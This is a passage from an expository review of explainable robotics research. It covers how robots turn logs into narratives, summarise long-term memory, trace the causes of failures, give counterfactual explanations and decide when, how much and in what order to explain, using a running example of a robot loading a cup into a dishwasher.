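The second column shows what the robot was trying to do, and the third shows what its body did. Even together, they don't prove that the robot picked up the cup, because its fingers would also close if the cup weren't there. To confirm that it picked up the cup, the robot needs evidence from a camera or a touch sensor.

Raw positions mean little to most people, so the system replaces them with the names of nearby landmarks, such as the sideboard. For a moving hand, it can also work out which landmark the hand is heading for:

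θ = arccos( r · r_obj / (|r| |r_obj|) )

Here r is the hand's movement, r_obj is a line from the start of that movement to a landmark, and θ is the angle between them. The system names the landmark with the smallest angle.

### Verbalisation

The same log can produce a long story or a single sentence. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, gave the name *verbalisation* to the process of turning a robot's experience into language, and defined three settings that control the result:

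- **Abstraction** sets the vocabulary. At the lowest of four levels, the robot gives map coordinates. Above that come angles, distances and times, then left and right turns, and finally the names of rooms and corridors.
- **Specificity** sets the amount of detail. The robot can describe every stretch of a route, give a summary for each floor, or give only the overall picture.
- **Locality** sets which part of the route to describe, which can be all of it, one building or floor, or the area around a single landmark.

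The program first chooses the vocabulary and labels the route with landmarks. It then cuts the route down to the part the person asked about and divides that part into segments. Finally, it fills in a sentence template for each segment and joins the sentences with "then".

Rosenthal and colleagues used this on a service robot that went from an office on the third floor to one on the seventh. For a researcher who wanted every detail, the robot listed the corridors, lift, bridge and kitchen it had passed. For someone who only wanted to know how far it had gone on the seventh floor, it reported travelling 56.18 metres in 75 seconds.

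The settings work for the cup too, if they apply to all of the robot's actions and not just its route:

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Names of places and objects | Distances and times |
| Specificity | Every action | Overall picture |
| Locality | The whole task | The area around the dishwasher |
| Result | "I went from the hall to the dishwasher and opened it. Then I went to the table, picked up the cup, took it back and loaded it." | "I spent 21 seconds at the dishwasher." |

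To check the method, Rosenthal and colleagues generated texts for 24 routes at all 36 combinations of settings. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words and overall pictures averaged 10 to 18, so the settings control the length. The researchers didn't test whether the texts helped anyone.

These texts also came from the planned route, and the algorithm treats planned and completed routes the same way. If a blocked corridor had forced a detour, the narrative would still have described the planned route.

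Zhu and colleagues avoided this by using the log, and they extended verbalisation from routes to handling objects. Their concise setting produces a readable account of a robot moving to the sink, picking up a green cup with its right hand and putting it down at a place setting. Their detailed setting reports hand movements to a millionth of a millimetre. They tested the system in a simulation where no action failed, so the tests did not cover descriptions of failures such as a dropped cup.

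### Summarising days or months of behaviour

A household robot soon collects more events than anyone would want to hear about. In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) shortened the record by keeping only selected moments. Their robot, a one-armed model called Stretch, did household jobs such as putting a dirty cup in the sink. Their program measures movement in the camera image and in the robot's joints, adds up whatever is above average, and keeps a moment each time the total reaches a threshold. It also keeps one whenever the robot starts a new step of its task. A language model then describes these moments, and is also given its earlier narration so that it doesn't repeat itself.

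This selection can miss the most important events, the failures. The recordings averaged 1,018 frames. When the program kept only the changes of step, it selected 12 frames per recording, and these captured 57% of the failures. Adding movement in the image and the joints raised this to 74% but required selecting 251 frames, and the language model would still have no material on about a quarter of the failures.

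A different kind of summary shows how a robot tends to behave, rather than what it did on one occasion. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, mention HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that uses short animations to show non-experts what a program can do. Summaries of this kind need a measure of which moments matter. One option is the gap between the best and worst action values in a state:

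I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In the hall, the cup robot can go to the dishwasher or the table. Going to the table first takes one extra action, so with the rewards used earlier, the importance of this state is 1. When the robot is holding the cup at the open dishwasher, it could load the cup or let go of it above a hard floor. The penalty for chipping the cup is 20 points, so the importance is more than 20. A summary of the most important moments would show the robot loading the cup. It would leave out the decision that puzzled the teammate, because that choice made little difference to the reward.

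The other way to shorten a record is to group actions under the goals they served. Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, built a system called H-EMV that arranges a robot's memories in a tree. For the cup, one branch might contain the following:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Summary | I tidied the kitchen after lunch |
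| Goal | Put the cup in the dishwasher |
| Event | I picked up the cup |
| Scene | The cup is on the table |
| Raw data | Camera images, sound and joint positions |

The program starts a new event when the scene, the action or the goal changes, or when somebody speaks. It then groups events by the goal the robot was pursuing. Above that level, a language model repeatedly groups related neighbouring entries and summarises each group, until a single entry covers everything. The resulting tree keeps the details underneath each summary, unlike a selection of moments, so the robot can go back to them when someone asks.

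### Answering questions from the log

When the teammate asks, "Where did you put my cup yesterday?", the language model in H-EMV starts with only the top of the tree. It opens yesterday's branch, searches for cups and moves down the branch until it finds the answer. If no summary mentions the cup's position, the model can call a second program to examine the stored images.

Bärmann and colleagues tested this on ARMAR-7, a newer robot in the same family, with 3.3 hours of recordings spread over two months. They wrote 30 questions and judged the answers by hand. For comparison, they also gave the language model Gemini the whole history as text, without the images:

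| Method | Fully correct | At least partly correct | Tokens in the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini reads the whole history | 43% | 53% | 227,000 |
| Gemini searches the tree | 33% | 73% | 10,500 |
| GPT-4o searches the tree | 43% | 70% | 12,800 |

Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model processes, and using more of them costs more. Searching the tree cost far less, but fewer than half of the answers were fully correct with every method. There were only 30 questions, so a difference of ten percentage points is three answers.

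The researchers then examined the 20 questions that Gemini had not answered fully correctly from the tree. In 19 of them, Gemini had trouble finding the right entry. For example, when asked about the last time the robot grasped the milk, Gemini opened the record of a different occasion. Seven answers were affected by problems in the tree itself, such as a summary that said only "performed various actions".

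Today's language models are much stronger than those of 2024, but finding the right memory was still the main problem in Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*. That paper introduces H²-EMV, which updates the tree while the robot works and deletes old details to save space. Each entry gets an expiry time:

τ = t_end + Δt · γ

Here t_end is when the event ended and Δt is a standard lifetime, such as 15 minutes for raw observations or a day for entries about goals. The factor γ is 1 at the lower levels and doubles with each level of summary above them. When an entry expires, a language model gives it a relevance score α, and the system extends its life by α · Δt. If the robot loads the cup at 12:00, the raw observation expires at 12:15. With a relevance score of 4, it would last another hour, until 13:15.

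The scores follow rules that the system learns from its user. If the teammate asks about the cup after the robot has forgotten it and then says, "You should always remember where you put my cups", the system adds that as a rule. When the system deletes an entry, it keeps a marker with the entry's time span, so the robot can tell the teammate that it no longer has the details.

On simulated tasks and 20.5 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7, H²-EMV reduced memory size by 45% and computation per question by 35%. Its accuracy rose by 70% between a first and a second round of questions, but the researchers deliberately exaggerated this effect by timing the first questions so that the relevant details had probably expired. In that first round, versions that forgot were only about half as successful as the same system without forgetting. Learned forgetting therefore suits questions that people ask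 regularly, but the robot may already have forgotten the details needed to answer an unusual question about a single accident.

A person may also ask about an event before the robot's memory includes it. When Bärmann and colleagues ran H²-EMV on the robot for several weeks, new events took an average of 47 seconds to enter the memory tree, and in one case 7.2 minutes. If someone hears a crash and immediately asks what happened, the robot may answer without any record of the crash.

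Questions about one recent task, like those put to HEXAR and its five explainers, are easier to answer because the system doesn't have to search the log for the relevant part.

Engineers can get similar help with software faults. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes an assistant for robots that run on ROS, a widely used set of robotics software. When researchers deliberately caused faults such as crashed programs and broken communication, the assistant identified the correct error every time, compared with 29% of the time for an earlier tool, ROSA. Its debugging reports were also highly accurate about which programs were involved. For the assistant's reasoning about a fault and its follow-through, the researchers say only that accuracy was above 50% on each criterion.

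### Finding the step that failed

A robot often notices a failure some time after its cause. Suppose a microphone picks up a crash at 10:00:39, while the robot is carrying a cup to the dishwasher. The robot drives on, tries to load the cup at 10:00:43 and finds its hand empty. If it looks only at the last step, it will say, "I couldn't load the cup because I wasn't holding it." Its teammate needs to know that the robot dropped the cup on the way.

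Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, use a language model to trace the cause in stages:

1. Turn the camera images, sounds and hand readings into a text record of objects, their positions and events.
2. After each subgoal, such as picking up the cup, check whether the recorded scene satisfies it.
3. If a subgoal has failed, ask the language model to find the cause in all the events up to that point.
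4. If every subgoal succeeded but the task still failed, ask what is wrong with the plan, given the final state of the room.

In the example, the first five steps pass the check, including the drive back, since the robot did reach the dishwasher. The loading step fails. The program goes back through the events and finds the crash, after which the robot's hand was empty.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 100 failures in a simulated home and 30 with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. An execution failure is one where an action goes wrong, and a planning failure is one where the plan itself is at fault:

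| | Correct explanation | Correct time of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, execution failures | 88% | 96% |
| Simulation, planning failures | 84% | 81% |
| Real arm, execution failures | 69% | 94% |
| Real arm, planning failures | 79% | 79% |

The program received perfect information about the objects and their states in the simulation, but on the real arm it had to recognise them itself, and its mistakes lowered the scores. A person controlled the real arm and acted out the failures, which may have made them tidier than the failures of a robot working alone.

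Sound helped with events that the camera missed. Without it, correct explanations of the real arm's execution failures dropped from 69% to 50%. The percentages imply only 16 such failures, so the difference is three cases.

The researchers also gave the explanations to a planning program and asked it to finish the failed tasks in the simulation. With an explanation, it succeeded in 79% of the execution failures, compared with 42% without one. For planning failures, the figures were 81% and 56%. In one task, a cup was blocking the coffee machine. The program moved the cup when it had an explanation and repeated the original plan when it didn't. This shows that the explanations contained enough information for a program to make repairs, but the test didn't have people make them.

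A year later, Wang and colleagues compared their system with REFLECT on 76 failures of the Stretch robot. Theirs was about 11% better at explaining failures and at spotting risks before anything went wrong, and about as good at identifying when the failure happened. Among other changes, they gave the language model the outcomes of earlier steps so that it could connect a problem in one part of a task with its cause in another.

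### Perception, planning and the physical world

The teammate opens the dishwasher and the cup isn't there. Three kinds of fault could be responsible, and each leaves a different trace:

| Fault | What happened | What is in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Physical world | The cup slipped out of the hand | A crash, then an empty hand |
| Planning | The plan ended with the cup on the worktop | Every action succeeded, but the goal isn't met |
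| Perception | The robot mistook a bowl for the cup | The robot picked up and loaded "the cup", with no sign of trouble |

A perception fault is the hardest kind of fault to find from a log, because the log contains the mistake. The robot records the bowl as a cup, so every subgoal appears to have succeeded, and any explanation based on the log will repeat the error. Bärmann and colleagues warn that the error from one misrecognised object can spread into higher-level summaries. A second source of evidence, such as the weight of the object in the hand, could expose the mistake.

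Marfil and colleagues review another approach to perceptual errors, in which the robot recreates the situation in a simulator and repeats it until it can determine what caused the strange reading.

### What would have prevented the failure

If the robot says "I dropped the cup", its teammate learns which step failed but not how to prevent another drop. For that, the robot needs to give a *counterfactual* explanation, which describes what would have happened if something had been different.

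Marfil and colleagues place this at the top of a ladder of causal reasoning by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. On the first rung, the robot observes regularities, for example that it often fails to pick up distant cups. On the second, it predicts the effect of an action it might take. On the third, it imagines a different past:

P(y_x | x′, y′)

A counterfactual probability is the probability that y would have happened if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and the result was y′. Suppose the cup stood 70 cm from the robot (x′) and the robot failed to pick it up (y′). The counterfactual probability is then how likely the robot would have been to succeed (y) if the cup had been 50 cm away (x).

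A behaviour tree, which controls a robot through ordered checks and actions, makes some counterfactuals easy to compute because the program can change one fact and run the tree again. In the cup robot's tree, the first unmet condition is an open dishwasher door, so the robot in the hall goes to the dishwasher. If the program marks the door as open, the tree moves on to getting the cup, and the robot goes to the table. The robot can truthfully say, "I went to the dishwasher first because it was closed. If it had been open, I would have gone to the table."

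This works for decisions because the tree makes them, but it doesn't work for physical outcomes. The tree contains an action for picking up the cup but no information about the length of the robot's arm. To say what would have happened at a distance of 50 cm, the robot needs a causal model that connects distance with success.

Love and colleagues used such a model in the part of HEXAR that explains failed requests for help. The method builds the model automatically and gives answers in a fixed form:

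"Y occurred because X = x. If X = x*, Y* would have occurred instead."

A language model then rewrites the answer in everyday words. In one test, the robot had detected a person who was too far away to ask for help. In another, the person had agreed to help but never confirmed that they had finished. Eight of the 20 test situations involved requests for help like these, and a single language model that read all the logs had difficulty explaining them.

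For the distant cup, the robot might say, "I couldn't pick it up because it was 70 cm away. If it had been within 60 cm, I could have reached it." A robot with a longer arm would also have succeeded, but the teammate can only move the cup. A causal model covers only the variables its designers included. If a wet cup slips out of the robot's hand and the model has no variable for wetness, the robot can't name the real cause.

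### Helping people fix the fault

In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) analysed an experiment that also involved a cup slightly out of reach. The 372 participants watched a video of a two-armed Baxter robot that had been asked to hand over the cup. Nobody told them that the robot couldn't reach it. Depending on the group, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half of the groups, it also shook its head.

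Participants in every group thought the robot should explain itself. The gestures sometimes added to the confusion, because people took its head shake as a refusal and didn't understand why the arm kept moving. Participants wanted to know why the robot had failed, and some wanted to know why it had disobeyed.

When Han and Yanco sorted people's reasons for wanting an explanation, these were the most common:

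| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| The failure was not what they expected | 98 (26.3%) |
| To confirm that the robot would do the task, do it correctly or be able to do it | 82 (22%) |
| To understand the robot better | About 53 (14.3%) |
| To fix the robot, help it or get it repaired | 43 (11.6%) |

Another 21 people wanted to know whether they should change something in their own behavior. Participants answered in their own words, so the figures reflect what came to mind, and more people might have chosen repair from a list. The robot never gave an explanation and the participants never tried to help it, so the study shows that people were interested in fixing faults but not whether explanations would enable them to do so.

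Das and colleagues came closer to testing this. They simulated a robot that had to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and made it fail for six different reasons, for example because the object was hidden or too far away. They then varied what the robot's explanation included. Applied to the cup, the four versions would be:

| Contents | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Failed action | "I couldn't pick up the cup." |
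| Failed action and context | "I couldn't pick up the cup because it is too far away." |
| Failed action and last success | "I found the cup but couldn't pick it up." |
| All of these | "I found the cup but couldn't pick it up because it is too far away." |

A fifth group got no explanation. The 70 participants, all non-experts, first judged six failures without help and then 12 more with their group's explanations. For each failure, they had to identify the cause and suggest a solution.

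Compared with no explanation, explanations with context helped people identify the cause and find the right solution, and so did explanations that mentioned the last successful action. Explanations with context also helped people identify the cause better than naming only the action did. The full version was especially valuable for internal faults, which people can't see by looking at the scene.

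Participants saw their score after every answer, and each of the six causes came up twice in the second part. Some may have learned which answer matched which wording, so the benefit could be smaller for someone seeing a fault for the first time.

Das and colleagues also trained a network on kitchen scenes to write the full version. When they tested it in an office, it produced exactly the right sentence 82% of the time on average. In a second experiment with 41 people, its explanations helped people identify causes about as much as handwritten ones did. People also did better at identifying solutions with its explanations than with none, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers had chosen this network from ten versions because it performed best on the same office scenes, so it might do less well elsewhere.

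Wang and colleagues tested their narrations in a similar way with 24 people, using four failures from the task of putting a cup in the sink. Participants saw either a video, a video with sensor data, selected images, or selected images with narration. They typed when and why the failure happened, and the researchers measured their accuracy and time. Wang and colleagues describe the outcome as more efficient failure recovery, but the participants only diagnosed the failures.

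No one in these experiments repaired a robot or changed its surroundings so that it could continue. The best evidence shows only that a sentence of context helps people choose the right remedy from a description of the failure. Moving a cup closer is easy once you know that distance is the problem, but freeing a jammed gripper may take skills that no explanation can provide.

### Missing events and missing reasons

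A log of a robot's actions doesn't record what the robot never tried to do. This caused the only case in which HEXAR chose the wrong explainer. The robot was supposed to deliver a book to the living room, but its plan left out the trip. When asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?", HEXAR used its navigation explainer, which returned that it didn't have enough information. The correct explanation was that the plan was missing a step.

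Other people's actions can be missing too. Liu and colleagues assume that nothing else in the room changes while the robot works. If a teammate moves the cup from the worktop to the sink, the robot has a record of the cup on the worktop and a later record without it. The domain model contains only the robot's own actions, so a program that searches it for a cause may attribute the cup's disappearance to the robot. Liu and colleagues also found their method less effective for failures in fine movement control, because the text record doesn't include details such as a slightly off-centre grip.

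A complete log can also fail to explain why the robot acted as it did. The six lines at the start of this section describe everything the robot did with the cup, but not why it first went to the dishwasher with an empty hand. A language model given those lines might invent a plausible reason. The robot can report the real reason only if it also saved the information it used to make the decision.

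Love and colleagues recommend that robots continuously log key events from their sensing, movement and decision-making, because designers can't foresee everything people will ask about. For the cup, one more log line at 10:00:00 would be enough: "Chose the plan with six actions. Fetching the cup first takes seven, because opening the door requires an empty hand."

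## When to explain, how much and in what order

The cup robot logs a reason for each of its choices, so it could read them all out as it works, but few people would want to listen to that. If it stays silent until somebody asks, its teammate may think it's broken. Stange and Kopp, in *Towards Robots at Meet Users’ Need for Explanation*, warn that people who can't follow a robot's decisions may suspect it of making mistakes, or even of refusing to cooperate. So the robot needs a way to tell which of its actions need explaining.

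### Surprise and the wish for an explanation

Cong Wang, Roberto Calandra and Verena Klös surveyed 33 people about this for *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. Participants saw a still picture of a robot in a kitchen and read short scenarios, each describing a chore and something unexpected the robot did. The paper's main example is very close to the cup task. Someone asks the robot to load the used cups, and it goes to the dishwasher and opens it, although the table was nearer.

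For each scenario, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Odds are the number of people who say yes divided by the number who say no. If half the people at one level of surprise want an explanation, 77% should want one at the next level up. If the ratings went into the model unchanged, the fitted share of people wanting an explanation rises from 42% among those who weren't surprised at all to 99% among those who were extremely surprised.

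Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, again from 1 to 5. Applied to the cup, they might sound like this:

| Contents | Example | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| The action | "I'm going to the dishwasher." | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | "I'm clearing up the kitchen." | 1.59 |
| The key circumstances | "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going to open it." | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and an unneeded action | "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going to open it. Then I'll go to the table." | 4.06 |
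| Many current beliefs | "The dishwasher is closed, the cup is on the table, and I can't open the door while I'm holding something." | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | "I'm going to open the dishwasher, fetch the cup and load it." | 3.34 |

The survey's design almost guaranteed the two lowest scores. Participants had just read what the chore was and what the robot did, so they learned nothing new from an explanation that gave only the goal or the action. The gap between 4.38 and 3.88 is more informative, because it suggests people prefer the relevant circumstance to a long list of beliefs.

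But relevance depends on what puzzles the person. In the questionnaire, the sentence saying that the robot can't open the dishwasher while holding things was part of the long list, but a teammate who wonders why the robot didn't fetch the cup first needs it.

The survey was small, and all the participants came from academic institutions. The analysis appears to treat their 120 ratings as independent, which would make the result look more precise than it is. Every scenario described an action that the researchers thought likely to surprise people, so the survey provides little evidence about a robot that comments on routine work. Participants also read about a kitchen rather than cooking in one, and their ratings might differ in practice.

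Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*, showed 186 people 16 videos of robots, including ones that succeeded, made errors, hesitated or behaved rudely, and asked how the robot should respond afterwards. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot simply did its job. Responses such as apologising or asking for help suited far fewer situations. In *Influence of different explanation types on robot-related human factors* (2024), a study of robot navigation, people rated apologetic explanations poorly on every measure and gave high ratings to explanations based on constraints. For the cup, the constraint would be that the robot needs an empty hand.

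### Keeping a list of expected actions

Wang, Calandra and Klös turned their finding into an algorithm. For each action *a*, the robot keeps a set N(*a*) of the actions that a person expects to come next. When it adopts a plan, it goes through the actions in order:

1. Look up the set for the current action.
2. If the next action is in the set, say nothing about it.
3. If it isn't, mark the next action for explanation and add it to the set.

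If all the sets start empty, the robot explains every new pair of actions once. A designer can also add pairs that people take for granted, such as going to the table and picking up the cup.

The published procedure only compares actions with each other, so it never checks the first action of a plan, which is the one that puzzled the teammate. The designer can fix this by treating the teammate's request as the step before it. Suppose the designer fills in the second column of this table:

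| Previous step | Expected next | What the robot does | Explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teammate's request | Go to the table | Goes to the dishwasher | Yes |
| Go to the dishwasher | Open it or load the cup | Opens it | No |
| Open the dishwasher | Load the cup | Goes to the table | Yes |
| Go to the table | Pick up the cup | Picks up the cup | No |
| Pick up the cup | Go to the dishwasher | Goes to the dishwasher | No |
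| Go to the dishwasher | Open it or load the cup | Loads the cup | No |

The robot speaks twice the first time it does the job and not at all the second time. If the sets had been empty, it would have explained all six actions on the first run.

A second algorithm selects what the robot says. It collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current routine and the larger routines that contain it, then finds the first upcoming action that will change one of those conditions. When the robot is in the hall, the condition is that the dishwasher door is closed. Going to the dishwasher doesn't change that, but opening it does, so the robot reports the condition and both actions: "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going over to open it." It doesn't mention its hand, because having an empty hand wasn't a condition for adopting the routine.

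The list of expected actions takes little computing, and the robot can keep a separate one for each person. But the list stores only pairs of actions, without the circumstances. Once the robot has explained why it goes straight to the dishwasher, it will never explain this again, even when the door is already open and the trip makes no sense. The robot also adds the pair whether or not the teammate was listening. The researchers ran both algorithms on a simulated household robot but didn't test whether people liked the timing of the explanations.

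### Other signs that someone needs an explanation

Things other than the robot's next action can also confuse people. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *A Taxonomy of Explanation Types and Need Indicators in Human–Agent Collaborations* and sorted the causes of confusion by whether they centre on the robot's behaviour, the user's mental state or something external. In the kitchen, these could be the detour to the dishwasher, a teammate who has lost track of the job, and a visitor who moves the cup.

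Krause and Vossen (2020), in *When to explain*, separate direct triggers from indirect ones. A question is a direct trigger, and so is urgency, as when the robot notices a danger that the person has overlooked. Indirect triggers include:

- signs of confusion, such as lowered eyebrows with tightened eyelids, head-scratching, or an "um" (which marks more uncertainty than "uh")
- the robot's own uncertainty, for example when two solutions seem equally likely
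- a conflict between what the robot and the person believe
- a disagreement about how to do the job, even though both understand the situation

Krause and Vossen proposed this list without testing it on a robot. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) gives a longer list for software, based on what people reported in an online study. It has 17 signs in the user's behaviour, eight events in the system, and 14 emotions or physical reactions. Wachowiak, in *When, What, and How to Explain?*, describes research on using eye gaze to detect confusion and its source. For example, if the teammate looks back and forth between the cup and the robot's empty hand, the robot could guess which decision needs explaining.

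Facial expressions are ambiguous, though. A teammate may be frowning at a message on their phone, and a robot that responds to every frown will interrupt often. Failed actions and uncertain decisions are more reliable cues for when to explain, because the robot can find them in its own log and the video survey suggests that people want them explained.

### How much to say

Someone who can't see where a robot is leading them needs more commentary than someone watching it cross a kitchen. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, built a four-legged guide robot that gives spoken comments as it walks. A language model receives the obstacles the camera has detected and, in some settings, the planned route. It produces a comment of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right".

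Twelve people followed the robot along a hallway by holding a rigid handle. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. Everyone tried three settings on two routes and filled in a questionnaire after each walk:

| The robot describes | It speaks every | Mean satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and the planned route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
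| Obstacles and the planned route | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

People were significantly more satisfied when the robot described both things every three seconds than when it did so every two. The advantage over describing obstacles alone was about as large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When describing both things every two seconds, the robot also used a longer history of camera images, so the shorter interval may not be the only reason for the low score.

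Participants liked to hear about an obstacle and then how to get round it, and they trusted the robot more when it did what it had announced. Their preference resembles the result of the kitchen survey, where explanations that paired a circumstance with an action did best.

The two blind or visually impaired participants didn't report feeling overloaded by the frequent comments, unlike some of the sighted participants. They liked hearing about an obstacle twice, once from a distance and again close up, and preferred words like "near" to exact distances. Two people are too few to establish how much blind users want to hear, but their responses show the risk of setting the amount by testing on sighted people in eye masks.

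Both also said the robot's definite tone made them trust it. That is worrying because the robot sometimes announced turns that weren't there, and its camera software didn't detect walls or support beams, which some participants bumped into. Young and colleagues found that satisfaction and trust were almost perfectly correlated (0.949). But people rated both on the same questionnaire, so the correlation doesn't show that better explanations produced the trust.

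### Spreading an explanation over the task

A robot with several facts to explain can give each one when it becomes relevant. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) call this *online explanation* in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*. The robot compares its plan with the one the person expects, finds the first action that differs, and corrects the person's mental model just enough to account for that action. It then carries on until the next difference.

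The cup explanation can't be split up this way, because the teammate has to know about both the door and the hand before the robot's first action makes sense. Now suppose the teammate also doesn't know that cups have to go into the dishwasher upside down. The robot's plan then has a seventh action, turning the cup over just before loading it. The robot can explain the door and the hand at the start, and wait until it is standing at the open dishwasher with the cup to explain that cups go in upside down.

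The researchers tried three rules for how closely the plans have to match. The strictest requires the person's expected plan to agree with the robot's from the first action up to the current point. A fact that explains the next action can make an earlier one look wrong again. The program checks for this and backtracks, so it has to prepare all the parts of the explanation before the robot starts. A looser rule compares only the next action, on the assumption that busy people don't reconsider what the robot has already done. Because several plans may be equally good, the third rule accepts the robot's actions so far if they fit any of them.

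On ten standard planning problems, each part contained between 1 and 1.7 facts on average, while a minimal explanation given all at once contained three to six. The third rule also needed fewer facts in total on every problem.

Zakershahrak and colleagues tested the idea by recruiting 150 online participants to supervise a simulated Mars rover. They didn't tell the participants that the rover had limited storage or that it had to calibrate its camera. The participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable while also solving spatial puzzles. Only two of the actions were questionable, and the researchers had inserted those at random.

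| How the rover explained | Correct judgements | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 80% | 7.3 |
| In parts, at arbitrary times | 75% | 8.8 |
| In parts, when relevant (three rules) | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |

Breaking up the explanation without regard to timing made people do worse than giving it all at once, so the benefit must come from hearing each fact when it matters, not just from hearing less at a time. People in the online groups also reported a lower workload. The three rules didn't differ significantly.

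The researchers analysed only 94 responses, excluding everyone who failed to spot the two random actions. This removed over a third of the participants for doing badly at the task being measured, so the results may not hold for less attentive people.

### Choosing the order

Even when the robot gives all its facts together, it has to choose which comes first. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two friends planning a shopping trip. One says that the car is ready and the rain will stop soon, and only then mentions that the shops are closed for a holiday. The other has been planning the trip by then and has to start again.

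The researchers assume that people revise the plan they expect after each fact, and that larger revisions take more effort. The best order has the smallest total:

minimise Σ ρ(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁)

Here Mᵢ is the person's mental model before a fact, Mᵢ₊₁ is the model after it, and ρ (rho) is the effort of getting from one to the other. A simple stand-in for ρ is the number of actions the person has to insert, delete or replace in the expected plan. For the teammate who is wrong about both the door and the hand, the two possible orders compare like this:

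| Order | Changes after the first fact | Changes after the second fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, then hand | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hand, then door | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the teammate hears about the door first, they add opening it to their plan, just before loading the cup. When they then hear about the hand, they have to delete that step and add going to the dishwasher and opening the door at the start of the plan. If they hear about the hand first, their plan stays the same because they think the door is already open. When they then hear about the door, they only have to add those two actions at the start. This order requires fewer changes to the plan, so by this measure the robot should say, "I need an empty hand to open the dishwasher, and it's closed."

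By this count, the first fact takes no effort, although it may sound pointless until the second is given. The actual method combines several measures of how the plan changes with features of the task, and learns their weights from the order in which people explain things to each other. In a simulated earthquake rescue, it matched 23 of 27 explanations that people gave in new scenarios.

Another group then had to find the fastest safe way out of a damaged nuclear plant, receiving facts one at a time about which passages were dangerous. The right plan was found by 26 of 27 people given the learned order, 41 of 48 given a random order, and 8 of 12 given the facts by distance from the starting point. The gap between the learned and random orders could easily be due to chance, but people given the learned order also reported a significantly lower overall workload.

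### Announcing the most informative actions

A robot that describes its plan usually begins with the first action, which may say very little about what it is up to. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, have the robot choose the actions that tell the listener most. The gain from an announcement *o* is how much more likely the robot's true plan π becomes in the listener's mind:

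gain(*o*) = log₂ P(π | *o*) − log₂ P(π)

Suppose someone walks into the kitchen and thinks the robot is equally likely to be loading the cup, taking out a clean plate, wiping the table or sweeping the floor. The true plan, loading the cup, then has a probability of 1/4. "I'm going to open the dishwasher" fits two of the four jobs, so the probability rises to 1/2, a gain of one bit. "I'm going to load the cup" fits only one job, so the probability rises to 1, a gain of two bits. The robot should announce its last action first because that gives the person more information.

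In one test, ten people tried to guess a warehouse robot's goal as they read more and more of its plan. When the most informative actions came first, they guessed correctly 85% of the time after about two actions. When the robot described the plan backwards, they needed about half of it to do as well, and when it started at the beginning, they needed almost all of it.

The method works well for someone who doesn't know the goal. It is less useful to the teammate, who knows the goal but wonders about the order of the actions. The formula treats an announcement as an unordered set of actions, and the five-action plan the teammate has in mind contains the same actions as the robot's plan, apart from one extra trip.

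### Acting as people expect

A robot can avoid some explanations by behaving as the observer expects, which is called *explicable* behaviour. Sreedharan and colleagues present this as the alternative to explaining, which changes the observer's expectations instead. Zakershahrak and colleagues point out that conforming to expectations often requires a less efficient plan, while a robot that explains itself can keep its most efficient one.

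One way to weigh these options is to add up three costs:

total = C(π) + α|E| + βS

C(π) is the cost of the robot's plan, |E| is the number of facts the robot explains, and S is the remaining surprise, measured as the plan's extra cost over the best plan in the person's corrected mental model. The weights α and β set how heavily each explained fact and each point of surprise count relative to one more action.

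Suppose the teammate knows about the door and the hand but is used to an older, slower robot, and believes that each trip across the kitchen costs 3. By those costs, opening the door first is 1 more expensive than fetching the cup first, so the teammate expects the robot to start with the cup. The real costs are 6 and 7. The robot has three options:

| Option | Total | α = 0.5, β = 3 | α = 2, β = 3 | α = 2, β = 0.5 |
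|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door first, say nothing | 6 + β | 9 | 9 | **6.5** |
| Door first, explain that it drives faster | 6 + α | **6.5** | 8 | 8 |
| Cup first, say nothing | 7 | 7 | **7** | 7 |

When explaining is easy, the robot should explain. If the teammate is on the phone, explaining becomes difficult, and the robot does better to fetch the cup first, even though this takes one extra action. If the teammate is also too busy to care what the robot does, the robot can open the door first and say nothing.

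A robot has more reason to explain itself when conforming to people's expectations has a higher cost. In the damaged building that Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues used for their experiments, the route people expected had almost three times the cost of the best one. Going by the averages they reported, the robot should take the best route and explain it if each correction has a cost below 2. Between 2 and 7.5, it should take the compromise route, which needs only one correction. Above 7.5, it should take the route the person expects.

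The formula needs values for α and β, which nobody can measure directly in a person. It also measures surprise by cost alone, although a person may find a plan odd for other reasons.

### Making the goal obvious

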